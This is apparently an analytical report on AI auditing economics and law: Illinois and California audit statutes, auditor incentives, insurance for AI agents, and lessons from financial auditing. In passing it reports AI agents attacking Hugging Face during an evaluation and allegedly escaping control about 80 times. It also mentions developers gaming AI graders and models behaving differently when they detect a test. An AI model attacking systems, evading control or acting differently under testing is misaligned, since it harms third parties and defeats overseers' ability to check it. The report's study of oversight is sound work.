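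Both explanations could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. The published accounts don't include details of what information the employees handled or shared, so it's unclear from them whether the dismissals were fair. But if employees believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous, access to documents will be less useful. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and might not have known what to ask for without those conversations.

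### Cheap AI or a crisis?

Incidents and politics, rather than cheap AI evaluation, might explain most of the growth in demand for evaluators. CNBC's October article describes evaluation as a relatively sleepy corner of the industry until about two months earlier. Three developments followed: METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, public calls by AI executives for outside scrutiny, and a voluntary White House accord. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under that accord, and it announced them in the same week that California sued it over the attack and dozens of other incidents.

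This explains the embedded evaluators well, but not all of the earlier growth. METR raised its $71 million over the six months ending in August, so it had been raising money for about five months before the attack. In its February progress report, METR (2026) was already "investing heavily in hiring", and its June report lists new researchers, engineers and operations staff. Vals also sells tests of ordinary professional work, which companies want regardless of attacks by agents.

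None of this shows that cheaper AI evaluation caused the earlier growth either. More capable models make AI evaluation cheaper, but they also worry donors and give companies more products to test. All three changes happened together, so the funding figures can't show how much each contributed.

The Hugging Face investigation shows more directly how they fit together. The incident created the demand for an investigation, and AI determined how much of it three people could do. Without AI, OpenAI would almost certainly not have paid people to do 65 years of reading. AI reduced the number of people involved if OpenAI would otherwise have had a larger team read a small sample, but it created work for three if OpenAI would otherwise have invited nobody.

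## Audits required by law

OpenAI could have refused to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, but some outside scrutiny of large developers will be mandatory from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first US law to do so, according to *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

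California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors by 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

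### Who may audit and who answers for the result

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety | Any auditor can seek designation by showing expertise | From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits |
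| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; the fee can't depend on the result | The same rule on fees, plus no operational or management dependence on the company | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no seeking a job with the company during the audit |
| Consequences of a false report | No penalty for the auditor in the Act | The auditor can lose its designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
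| Automated tools | Not mentioned, but the report must describe the audit's methods | Not named, but applicants must list the technologies they propose to use | Not mentioned in the official digest |

In SB 813, an "AI auditor" is a person or organisation that audits AI, so an AI system can't be one. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to have access to human experts, but doesn't specify how much of the work those experts must do.

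The independence rules mainly concern money and jobs. Accenture, the embedded evaluator that also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might fail AB 1405's test for conducting a covered audit of Anthropic. In Illinois, its eligibility would depend on whether a business partnership counts as a "financial interest", a term the Act doesn't define. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit.

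No rule in the three laws clearly covers an auditor that uses the developer's own model as its AI grader. Such an auditor could be financially independent and still miss the same problems the model misses. SB 813's ban on operational dependence might apply if the state agency interpreted it that way.

The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report its assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer writes it, so the auditor has little to check if the developer makes only minimal commitments.

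The same section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a careful auditor might test a model to find out whether the developer's published claims are true. A less careful auditor could confirm only that the developer ran its own tests, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough.

The Act's penalties apply to the developer, not the auditor, even if the auditor signs a false report. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Other laws still apply, and the next section covers professional liability.

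### What the lead auditor can leave to AI

Under the Illinois Act, the lead auditor must sign the audit report and certify its results, and the report must list the personnel involved. A person must therefore be accountable for the results, but the Act leaves the other steps of the audit open to automation.

Much of this work suits an AI system. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that senior staff will review every risk assessment before a release. An AI system could list each promise in the framework, search thousands of internal documents for evidence on each one, and flag every release that came before its review. A person would then check the flags. Without an AI system, human auditors would probably have to examine only a sample of the documents.

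Assessing internal controls is harder to automate. The auditor has to judge how the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for safety, and an organisation chart won't show whether they could stop a launch. Employees may know, but they may tell a person they trust more than they would write in a document, so an AI system that reads every record could still miss what they know.

The developer can also limit automation without meaning to. To protect its secrets, it may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor may then be unable to load the documents into its own AI system. It would have to have people read them or use a model the developer provides, as METR did when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate OpenAI's agents.

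### Paying to be believed

Developers can already test their own models cheaply, but they hire outsiders partly because customers, regulators and the public have reason to doubt a company's report on itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the registry bill, presents third-party audits as a way to create trust in AI systems.

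In the cost condition from the first section, this is B, the cost of not being believed. Suppose a developer has 200 business customers, and each would spend $10,000 checking its safety claims. The customers recover that money by paying the developer less. If a signed audit satisfies 90% of them, the developer's costs might look like this:

| What the developer buys | Price | Customers' own checks | Total |
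|---|---|---|---|
| An AI test that nobody signs | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,020,000 |
| A signed audit with 2,000 hours of human work at $300 an hour | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| A signed audit with the same AI test and 100 hours of human work | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

Most of an audit's value comes from the signature, because the signer has something to lose if the report is wrong. The unsigned test therefore costs the most overall despite its lowest purchase price, even if it finds every fault that the auditors would.

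The last row is best for the developer, but only if customers trust both signed audits equally. If they learned that the lead auditor had spent only 100 hours on the work, some might go back to doing their own checks. That could be a mistake, because an AI system that reads every document could catch violations that people reading a sample would miss. Customers need evidence of how many violations each method finds, and hours of work are a poor measure of that.

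### A minimum number of audits, but not of hours

The Illinois duty guarantees some demand for auditors however cheap AI testing becomes. If ten developers qualify, auditors must sign at least ten reports a year. Those audits would employ about ten people full time if each took 2,000 hours, but only one person for half the year if each took 100 hours.

Even the number of audits depends on the penalties. A $600,000 audit costs less than the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money would probably buy it. It might skip a deeper audit that cost $2 million. Skipping it would be risky because a missing audit also means a missing report. If the attorney general treated the two as separate violations, the penalties could reach $4 million, and a reputation for dodging audits could cost the developer far more.

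A federal law could replace Illinois's audit requirement, because developers may meet the state requirement by following a designated federal rule with equivalent or stricter audits. Congress is considering the Frontier Act, which would require testing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

The price of an audit will depend on what counts as an adequate one. The Illinois Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but methods for auditing AI are still new and disputed. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers clarified the auditor's qualifications and the contents of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns. Auditors still have a lot of discretion. If a developer can meet its duty with either of the signed audits in the example,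 a firm that insists on 2,000 hours has to explain why its report is worth $550,000 more.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. Both could be right, because O'Shaughnessy's concern is most serious when the legal minimum is low or unclear.

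California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise in November 2026 on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. He also asked them whether it should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

A useful standard would measure what an audit catches. For example, a regulator could hide 20 known violations in a set of realistic company records and require each firm to publish how many it found. A firm that found 18 using AI and 100 hours of human work would deserve business more than one that found 12 in 2,000 hours. However, real violations may be harder to find than planted ones, as with faults in models.

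### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market for private regulators in 2023. The government would set safety outcomes and license private firms to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these firms. Competition would push the firms to find better and cheaper methods, which a government agency might be slow to develop. A firm that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its licence.

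Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports a similar but voluntary system, in which developers who join would get some protection from lawsuits. He argues that verifiers could keep technical facts separate from the political decision about what to require.

The economist Keller Scholl disputes this in an opinion piece, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, arguing that verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to another agency. An agency that refused to give the top rating would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

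Scholl also points out that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. A fine that small is a weak deterrent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $3 million from a client over several years and will lose the client if it writes a harsh report. If a false report has a 10% chance of coming to light, lying is more profitable than honesty unless the auditor expects to lose more than $30 million when caught. A $745,000 fine adds only $74,500 to the expected cost of lying.

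Damage to an auditor's reputation could supply the rest of the penalty, as it did for Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, whose clients abandoned the firm. But in a market of ten large developers, each worth $3 million to an auditor, the most an auditor could lose is $30 million, and only if it served all ten and lost every one. An accounting firm with thousands of other clients has more to lose, which is a reason to let such firms into the market even if they know less about AI.

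Licensing helps only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. Catastrophes are too rare to show the difference quickly. If a bad verifier's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance that they caused none in ten years. The government would need something it can measure sooner, such as the share of planted violations a verifier finds.

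Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve auditors' methods. The government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to firms that find more planted violations. Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists both support another remedy, in which companies and governments would pool money to pay evaluators.

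SB 813 started closer to Freedman's proposal than it ended. Fathom was the bill's source, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified model. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

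The final law has neither the immunity nor the commission. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers less reason to hire a verifier, but it also makes a lenient certificate less valuable to them, because they can't use it to block a lawsuit and a court can ask how good the audit was.

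The Illinois Act also does little to address Scholl's main concern. The developer picks and pays its auditor, and nothing in the Act stops it from choosing a more lenient one the next year. But the developer must publish a redacted copy of each report, so outsiders could at least notice the change.

The cost of running California's programme could also affect competition among auditors. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that a 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 auditors had to cover that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might have to stop doing covered audits.

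### Voluntary commitments and assurance levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more testing of the models themselves. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment or an early search turns up no qualified evaluator.

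A shortage of evaluators would therefore force developers in Illinois to compete for auditors and pay more. Under the European code, some developers could instead go without an outside evaluation, though they would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the model's risks. If AI systems let each evaluator handle more models, developers would find it harder to use a shortage as an excuse for skipping the evaluation.

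The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 includes internal controls and an external auditor. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it creates demand for audits only as long as the companies care about keeping their word.

These arrangements are described in similar words but involve very different amounts of checking. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed four assurance levels in January 2026 to make the differences visible. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of an AI system over a limited period. The middle levels give auditors deeper access and a broader view of the company. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

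AI systems could already do most of the work at the lowest level. An auditor could run Petri on a model, read the transcripts with the worst scores, check the AI grader against planted failures and sign the report. The middle levels need more people, because auditors have to interview staff and judge how the company makes decisions.

At the highest level, AAL-4, auditors would need AI systems to keep up with a constant flow of records. But they couldn't rely on those systems alone, because a dishonest developer could practise on a similar AI grader until its records passed, or keep the damaging ones off the system. People would have to design surprise checks, protect informants and make sure the records were complete. AAL-4 would therefore probably need both more AI and more human work than the other levels.

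### California's suit against OpenAI

Developers will buy more checking if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, whatever the statutes require of auditors. California is testing whether OpenAI has to pay for such harm. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

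California's complaint against OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes the state's charge that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from its risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

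OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also cited the independent report on the attack as evidence of openness, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's allegations, including the claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

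The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the suit concerns harm caused by testing as well as harm that testing failed to prevent. A developer that runs thousands of agents through hacking tests has to pay to isolate and monitor them, and may have to pay for any damage if they escape. The cost condition leaves out these expenses.

The case could also affect whether AI systems may do the monitoring. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. If a court decided that proper oversight required people, developers would have to hire more of them, however cheap the automated monitors were. The court might instead decide the case on narrower grounds, such as whether OpenAI's public promises were deceptive.

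A win for the state would make developers bear more of the damage from their failures. In the earlier example, a company that bore a fifth of the damage did better by skipping a $25 check, because the check would have saved it an average of only $20. If lawsuits raised its share to half, the check would save it an average of $50, and it would have reason to pay for it.

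## What financial auditing shows about fees, staff and liability

Accounting firms already face the kind of pressure that California's lawsuit would put on OpenAI. When they approve false accounts, clients and investors can sue them and regulators can fine them. Audits of AI models are too new for researchers to study the effects of automation, but accounting firms have used AI since the early 2010s, long enough to study what happened to their errors, fees and staff.

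### Errors, fees and jobs after firms hired AI staff

*Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to count the AI specialists at 36 of the largest US accounting firms from 2010 to 2019. It compared three-year growth in each firm's share of AI specialists with the firm's audit quality, fees and later staff numbers. The main measure of quality was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Companies restated about 14% of the accounts in the sample.

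The table shows the estimated effect of about seven more AI specialists per 10,000 employees, a typical difference in AI hiring (one standard deviation).

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All restatements | 5 percentage points fewer |
| Material restatements (about 3% of accounts) | 1.4 percentage points fewer |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three |
| Accounting staff | No clear change for two years, then 3.6% lower after three and 7.1% after four |
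| Junior accounting staff | 5.7% lower after three years, 11.8% after four |

A fall of five percentage points from 14% is a drop of more than a third, which is a large effect to attribute to seven people in 10,000. Firms that hired AI specialists may also have been improving in other ways. Fedyk and colleagues controlled for the hiring of software engineers and data analysts, and for AI staff at the client, and the result barely changed. But their main comparison doesn't control for every lasting difference between accounting firms, such as better training.

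The number of accounting employees in the sample rose from about 54,000 in 2010 to 99,000 in 2019. The study therefore suggests that firms that invested more in AI added accountants more slowly than they otherwise would have, while the industry as a whole kept growing.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, dispute the earlier finding that staff growth fell. They compared 648 local audit offices before and after some of them hired AI staff. The offices that hired AI staff ended up with 4.3% more auditor jobs than those that did not, mainly at junior and middle levels. Law and Shen also reran the earlier analysis and found that the fall in staff growth may depend on how the model accounts for firm size.

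Both results could be true if firms placed AI staff in offices that were already growing and hired fewer people elsewhere. Law and Shen tried to rule out the possibility that AI staff went to growing offices by using the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices would hire, and their result held. They also found that offices with AI staff made fewer errors when judging whether a client might fail, whereas Fedyk and colleagues found no such link. Both studies found that AI improved some measure of quality, but neither covers the language models that firms use today.

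Recent job advertisements show a change in whom firms want to hire. For *Big Four post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors*, the Financial Times used a language model to classify 50,000 adverts posted between January 2020 and January 2026, and reporters checked a random sample of 500. The analysis left out graduate and intern posts, so it doesn't cover the juniors whose jobs are most in dispute.

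### Who keeps the savings

In 2025 KPMG International, the global body of one of the four largest accounting firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to hire another firm if it didn't get a significant fee cut, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000, or 14%.

KPMG also argued that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew the business, so AI may explain only part of the $59,000 reduction. When reporters asked about its own pricing, KPMG said that AI can improve efficiency but that developing and running the systems can add costs. Grant Thornton similarly said that it has to pay for both people and technology.

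Most audit clients haven't had a fee cut like KPMG's. A survey of the European market in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen in every country but one. Law and Shen found no evidence that AI lowered the total cost of an audit to the client, and the partners they interviewed said fees had not fallen. In *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, Park, Wu and colleagues found no systematic change in fees when the clients themselves adopted AI.

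Competition seems to lower audit fees more than AI does. FERF's release about a survey of finance executives, *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, reports that organisations that invited competing bids got fee reductions of 25% to 30%, even when they stayed with the same auditor. That is about twice KPMG's discount, and the clients didn't need to know how much AI had saved.

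Developers of AI models will have less bargaining power if few qualified auditors exist. In the earlier example, an auditor could use AI to do for $50,000 what had taken $600,000 of human work. With no rival, it could charge the developer $500,000 and keep most of the saving. In the cost condition, the AI audit would then look nearly as expensive as the human one, even though the work had become cheap.

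### What the firms don't measure

The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, examined how the six largest accounting firms approve automated tools. All six checked that a tool produced reliable results before using it, for example by comparing its output with the expected answer. Some tried new tools on lower-risk audits first. But only two firms listed a tool's limitations in the approval documents, while others covered them in training material.

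The firms did much less after a tool went into use. They mainly tracked usage for licensing, and the regulator found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*. The regulator said firms were working on ways to monitor that impact.

Part of the problem is that a single firm has too few failures to learn from. Suppose a new tool cuts material restatements from 3% of audits to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a firm would need about 16,800 audits with the tool and as many without it. EY, the firm with the most audits in Fedyk and colleagues' sample, averaged 1,124 a year, so it would need about 30 years to complete that many.

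Other evidence is quicker to collect but harder to interpret. EY attributes its better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, but it also simplified its procedures and spent more on training and pay. Half of the finance executives in the survey said AI had improved their latest audit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026), but clients see only some of an auditor's work and can't count the errors the auditor missed.

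A firm could get an answer much sooner by planting errors and comparing how well teams find them with and without the tool. Accountants have decades of real errors to copy for such a test.

### Who is responsible when software does the work

The audit firm and the partner in charge "retain full responsibility for audit quality" when they use AI, according to the UK Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also holds the partner responsible for the audit and its performance, with no exception for work done by software.

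This gives the partner a reason to check the software, but it doesn't explain how. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the ways an audit can go wrong into three groups:

- **The output is deficient.** Someone asks an AI system to assess a company's financial controls one at a time and then combine the results. It overlooks a weakness that several controls share, because nobody asked it to look for one.
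- **A person misuses a sound output.** An AI system summarises the parts of a contract that concern leases, and the auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contract.
- **The method breaks the auditing standards.** The software works and people use it as instructed, but the firm's instructions don't meet the standards.

A test of the AI system's accuracy would reveal only the first of these. To detect the second, the firm has to test the auditor and the software together. To detect the third, it needs somebody who knows the standards well enough to see that a procedure is inadequate even when it runs smoothly.

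The US board has also changed its standards for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to pick out items for further investigation must consider whether those items point to an error in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. This could create a lot of work. Alkan reports in *Audit's not-so-secret agents* that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year. If software flagged one line in a million and each flag took 15 minutes to investigate, EY's auditors would need 350,000 hours a year.

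When auditors could read only a sample, nobody expected them to find every bad entry. They lose that excuse when software reads every line, and a flag they ignored could become evidence in a lawsuit. AI can raise an auditor's liability even when it finds more errors than people did. An auditor of AI models could face the same risk if its software flagged a dangerous transcript that no person opened.

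### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

A 2025 case shows what a missed error can cost the firm that signs a report. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and computer system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. This was an assurance review, which is a check for a client's benefit, not an audit of accounts.

The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book attributed to one of his colleagues. He told the Associated Press that he had never heard of the book and that its title sounded implausible. The report also cited other works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

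In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, removing the false material and disclosing that the team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it didn't publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

Deloitte hasn't published how much time the model saved. If the refunded instalment was A$100,000 and an hour of staff time costs A$300, the model would have had to save 333 hours to cover the refund, almost a quarter of the hours the whole fee would buy at that rate. This rough estimate excludes the cost of correcting the report and any business Deloitte lost because of the publicity.

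Checking the original report's references, of which there were about 140, would have been cheap by comparison. At ten minutes each, a junior employee could have looked them all up in about 23 hours, for A$7,000. That is worth paying if the chance of losing A$100,000 is more than 7%. If the damage to Deloitte's reputation cost another A$1 million, the break-even chance would fall below 1%.

A second language model might have caught some of the false references, especially if it could search a library catalogue. But the person who caught them had no role in the review. He happened to know the supposed author's work and could read the report because the department had published it. Developers may redact the audit reports that Illinois will require, so outsiders will have fewer chances to find such mistakes.

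The refund also shows how little a client may recover, since it covered only part of the fee and was not based on the harm that a wrong recommendation could have done to jobseekers. An auditor of AI models that only had to return its fee would have far too little reason to prevent a $100 million failure.

### Insurance that depends on tests

An auditor can buy professional liability insurance, which pays when a client or investor proves that the auditor's negligence caused a loss. An ordinary policy may cover an error whether a person or a program made it, but some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' policies that applies to almost any claim arising from the use, development or deployment of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative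 AI in general business liability policies, effective January 2026.

A firm whose insurance policy contained Berkley's wording could save money by letting AI do the work but then have to pay for the AI's mistakes itself. Software suppliers often limit their liability for product failures, so the firm can't count on recovering the loss from them. It might do better to keep people on the riskiest steps, buy separate cover or charge more for signing.

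The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents, covering the kind of risk that other insurers are excluding. It ties this insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. To get a certificate, a company has to let testers attack its agent and have an outside auditor review its safeguards. The testers repeat the attacks at least every quarter, because an agent can change after it passes. Much of the attacking can be automated, but people decide whether the company should get the certificate.

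This arrangement corrects one weakness of ordinary audits. An auditor gets its fee whether or not it misses something, but an insurer loses money when a certified agent fails. AIUC still earns more if more companies pass, and it wrote the standard they must meet. Its incentive to be strict therefore depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than transferring to other insurers.

### Pricing a failure that an AI auditor missed

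To set a premium for missed failures, an insurer has to estimate what share of products have a serious failure, what share of those failures the AI auditor misses, what share of missed failures lead to a claim, and how much a claim costs. Suppose 5% of products have a serious failure, the AI auditor misses 10% of those, half of the missed failures lead to a claim, and a claim costs $10 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 × $10 million, or $25,000 per product.

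The miss rate is very uncertain unless somebody has tested the auditor on many known failures. If it caught 18 of 20 planted failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%, which would put the expected loss between $3,000 and $79,000. If it caught 180 of 200, the expected loss would narrow to between $15,500 and $37,500. Better evidence about the AI auditor could therefore lower the premium even if the auditor didn't improve.

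The insurer also has to know whether its customers' failures will happen together. Suppose it covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. It would pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, $40 million covers every claim in all but about one year in 290. But if the companies all rely on the same AI auditor, and one blind spot would make them all fail at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

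Investors want a return on the money an insurer keeps in reserve. If they want 8% on the reserves above expected claims, each company's premium would be about $124,000 when failures are independent and $892,000 when they are shared, before the insurer's other costs. The average loss is the same in both cases. An insurer therefore has a good reason to ask which model did the grading, and to charge less to a company that used a different kind of check.

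Car insurers can estimate such figures from millions of past accidents. An insurer of AI systems has few past claims, and they may concern models that nobody uses any more. It can cap what it pays, but the developer or the public then bears any losses above the cap.

### How far the comparison goes

Financial auditors check accounts against settled standards, and they can often compare a figure with last year's or with a bank's records. Fedyk and colleagues found that AI hiring was associated with a restatement rate 6.5 percentage points lower among the oldest third of clients but only 4.3 points lower among the youngest, which had probably accumulated less data. A new AI model, like a young client, has little past data to compare against, and some of its behaviour has no agreed standard.

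Accounting errors also tend to be discovered. Fedyk and colleagues allowed up to three years for companies to find errors and restate their accounts. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period, and a failure that never caused visible harm may leave no public record. Without something like a restatement, researchers can't compare auditors of AI models by how often they were wrong.

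The experience of accounting firms is a better guide to checking a developer's records against its promises than to predicting what its model will do. Managers sometimes hide fraud from their auditors, but last year's transactions don't change when an auditor looks at them, whereas a model may behave differently once it detects a test.
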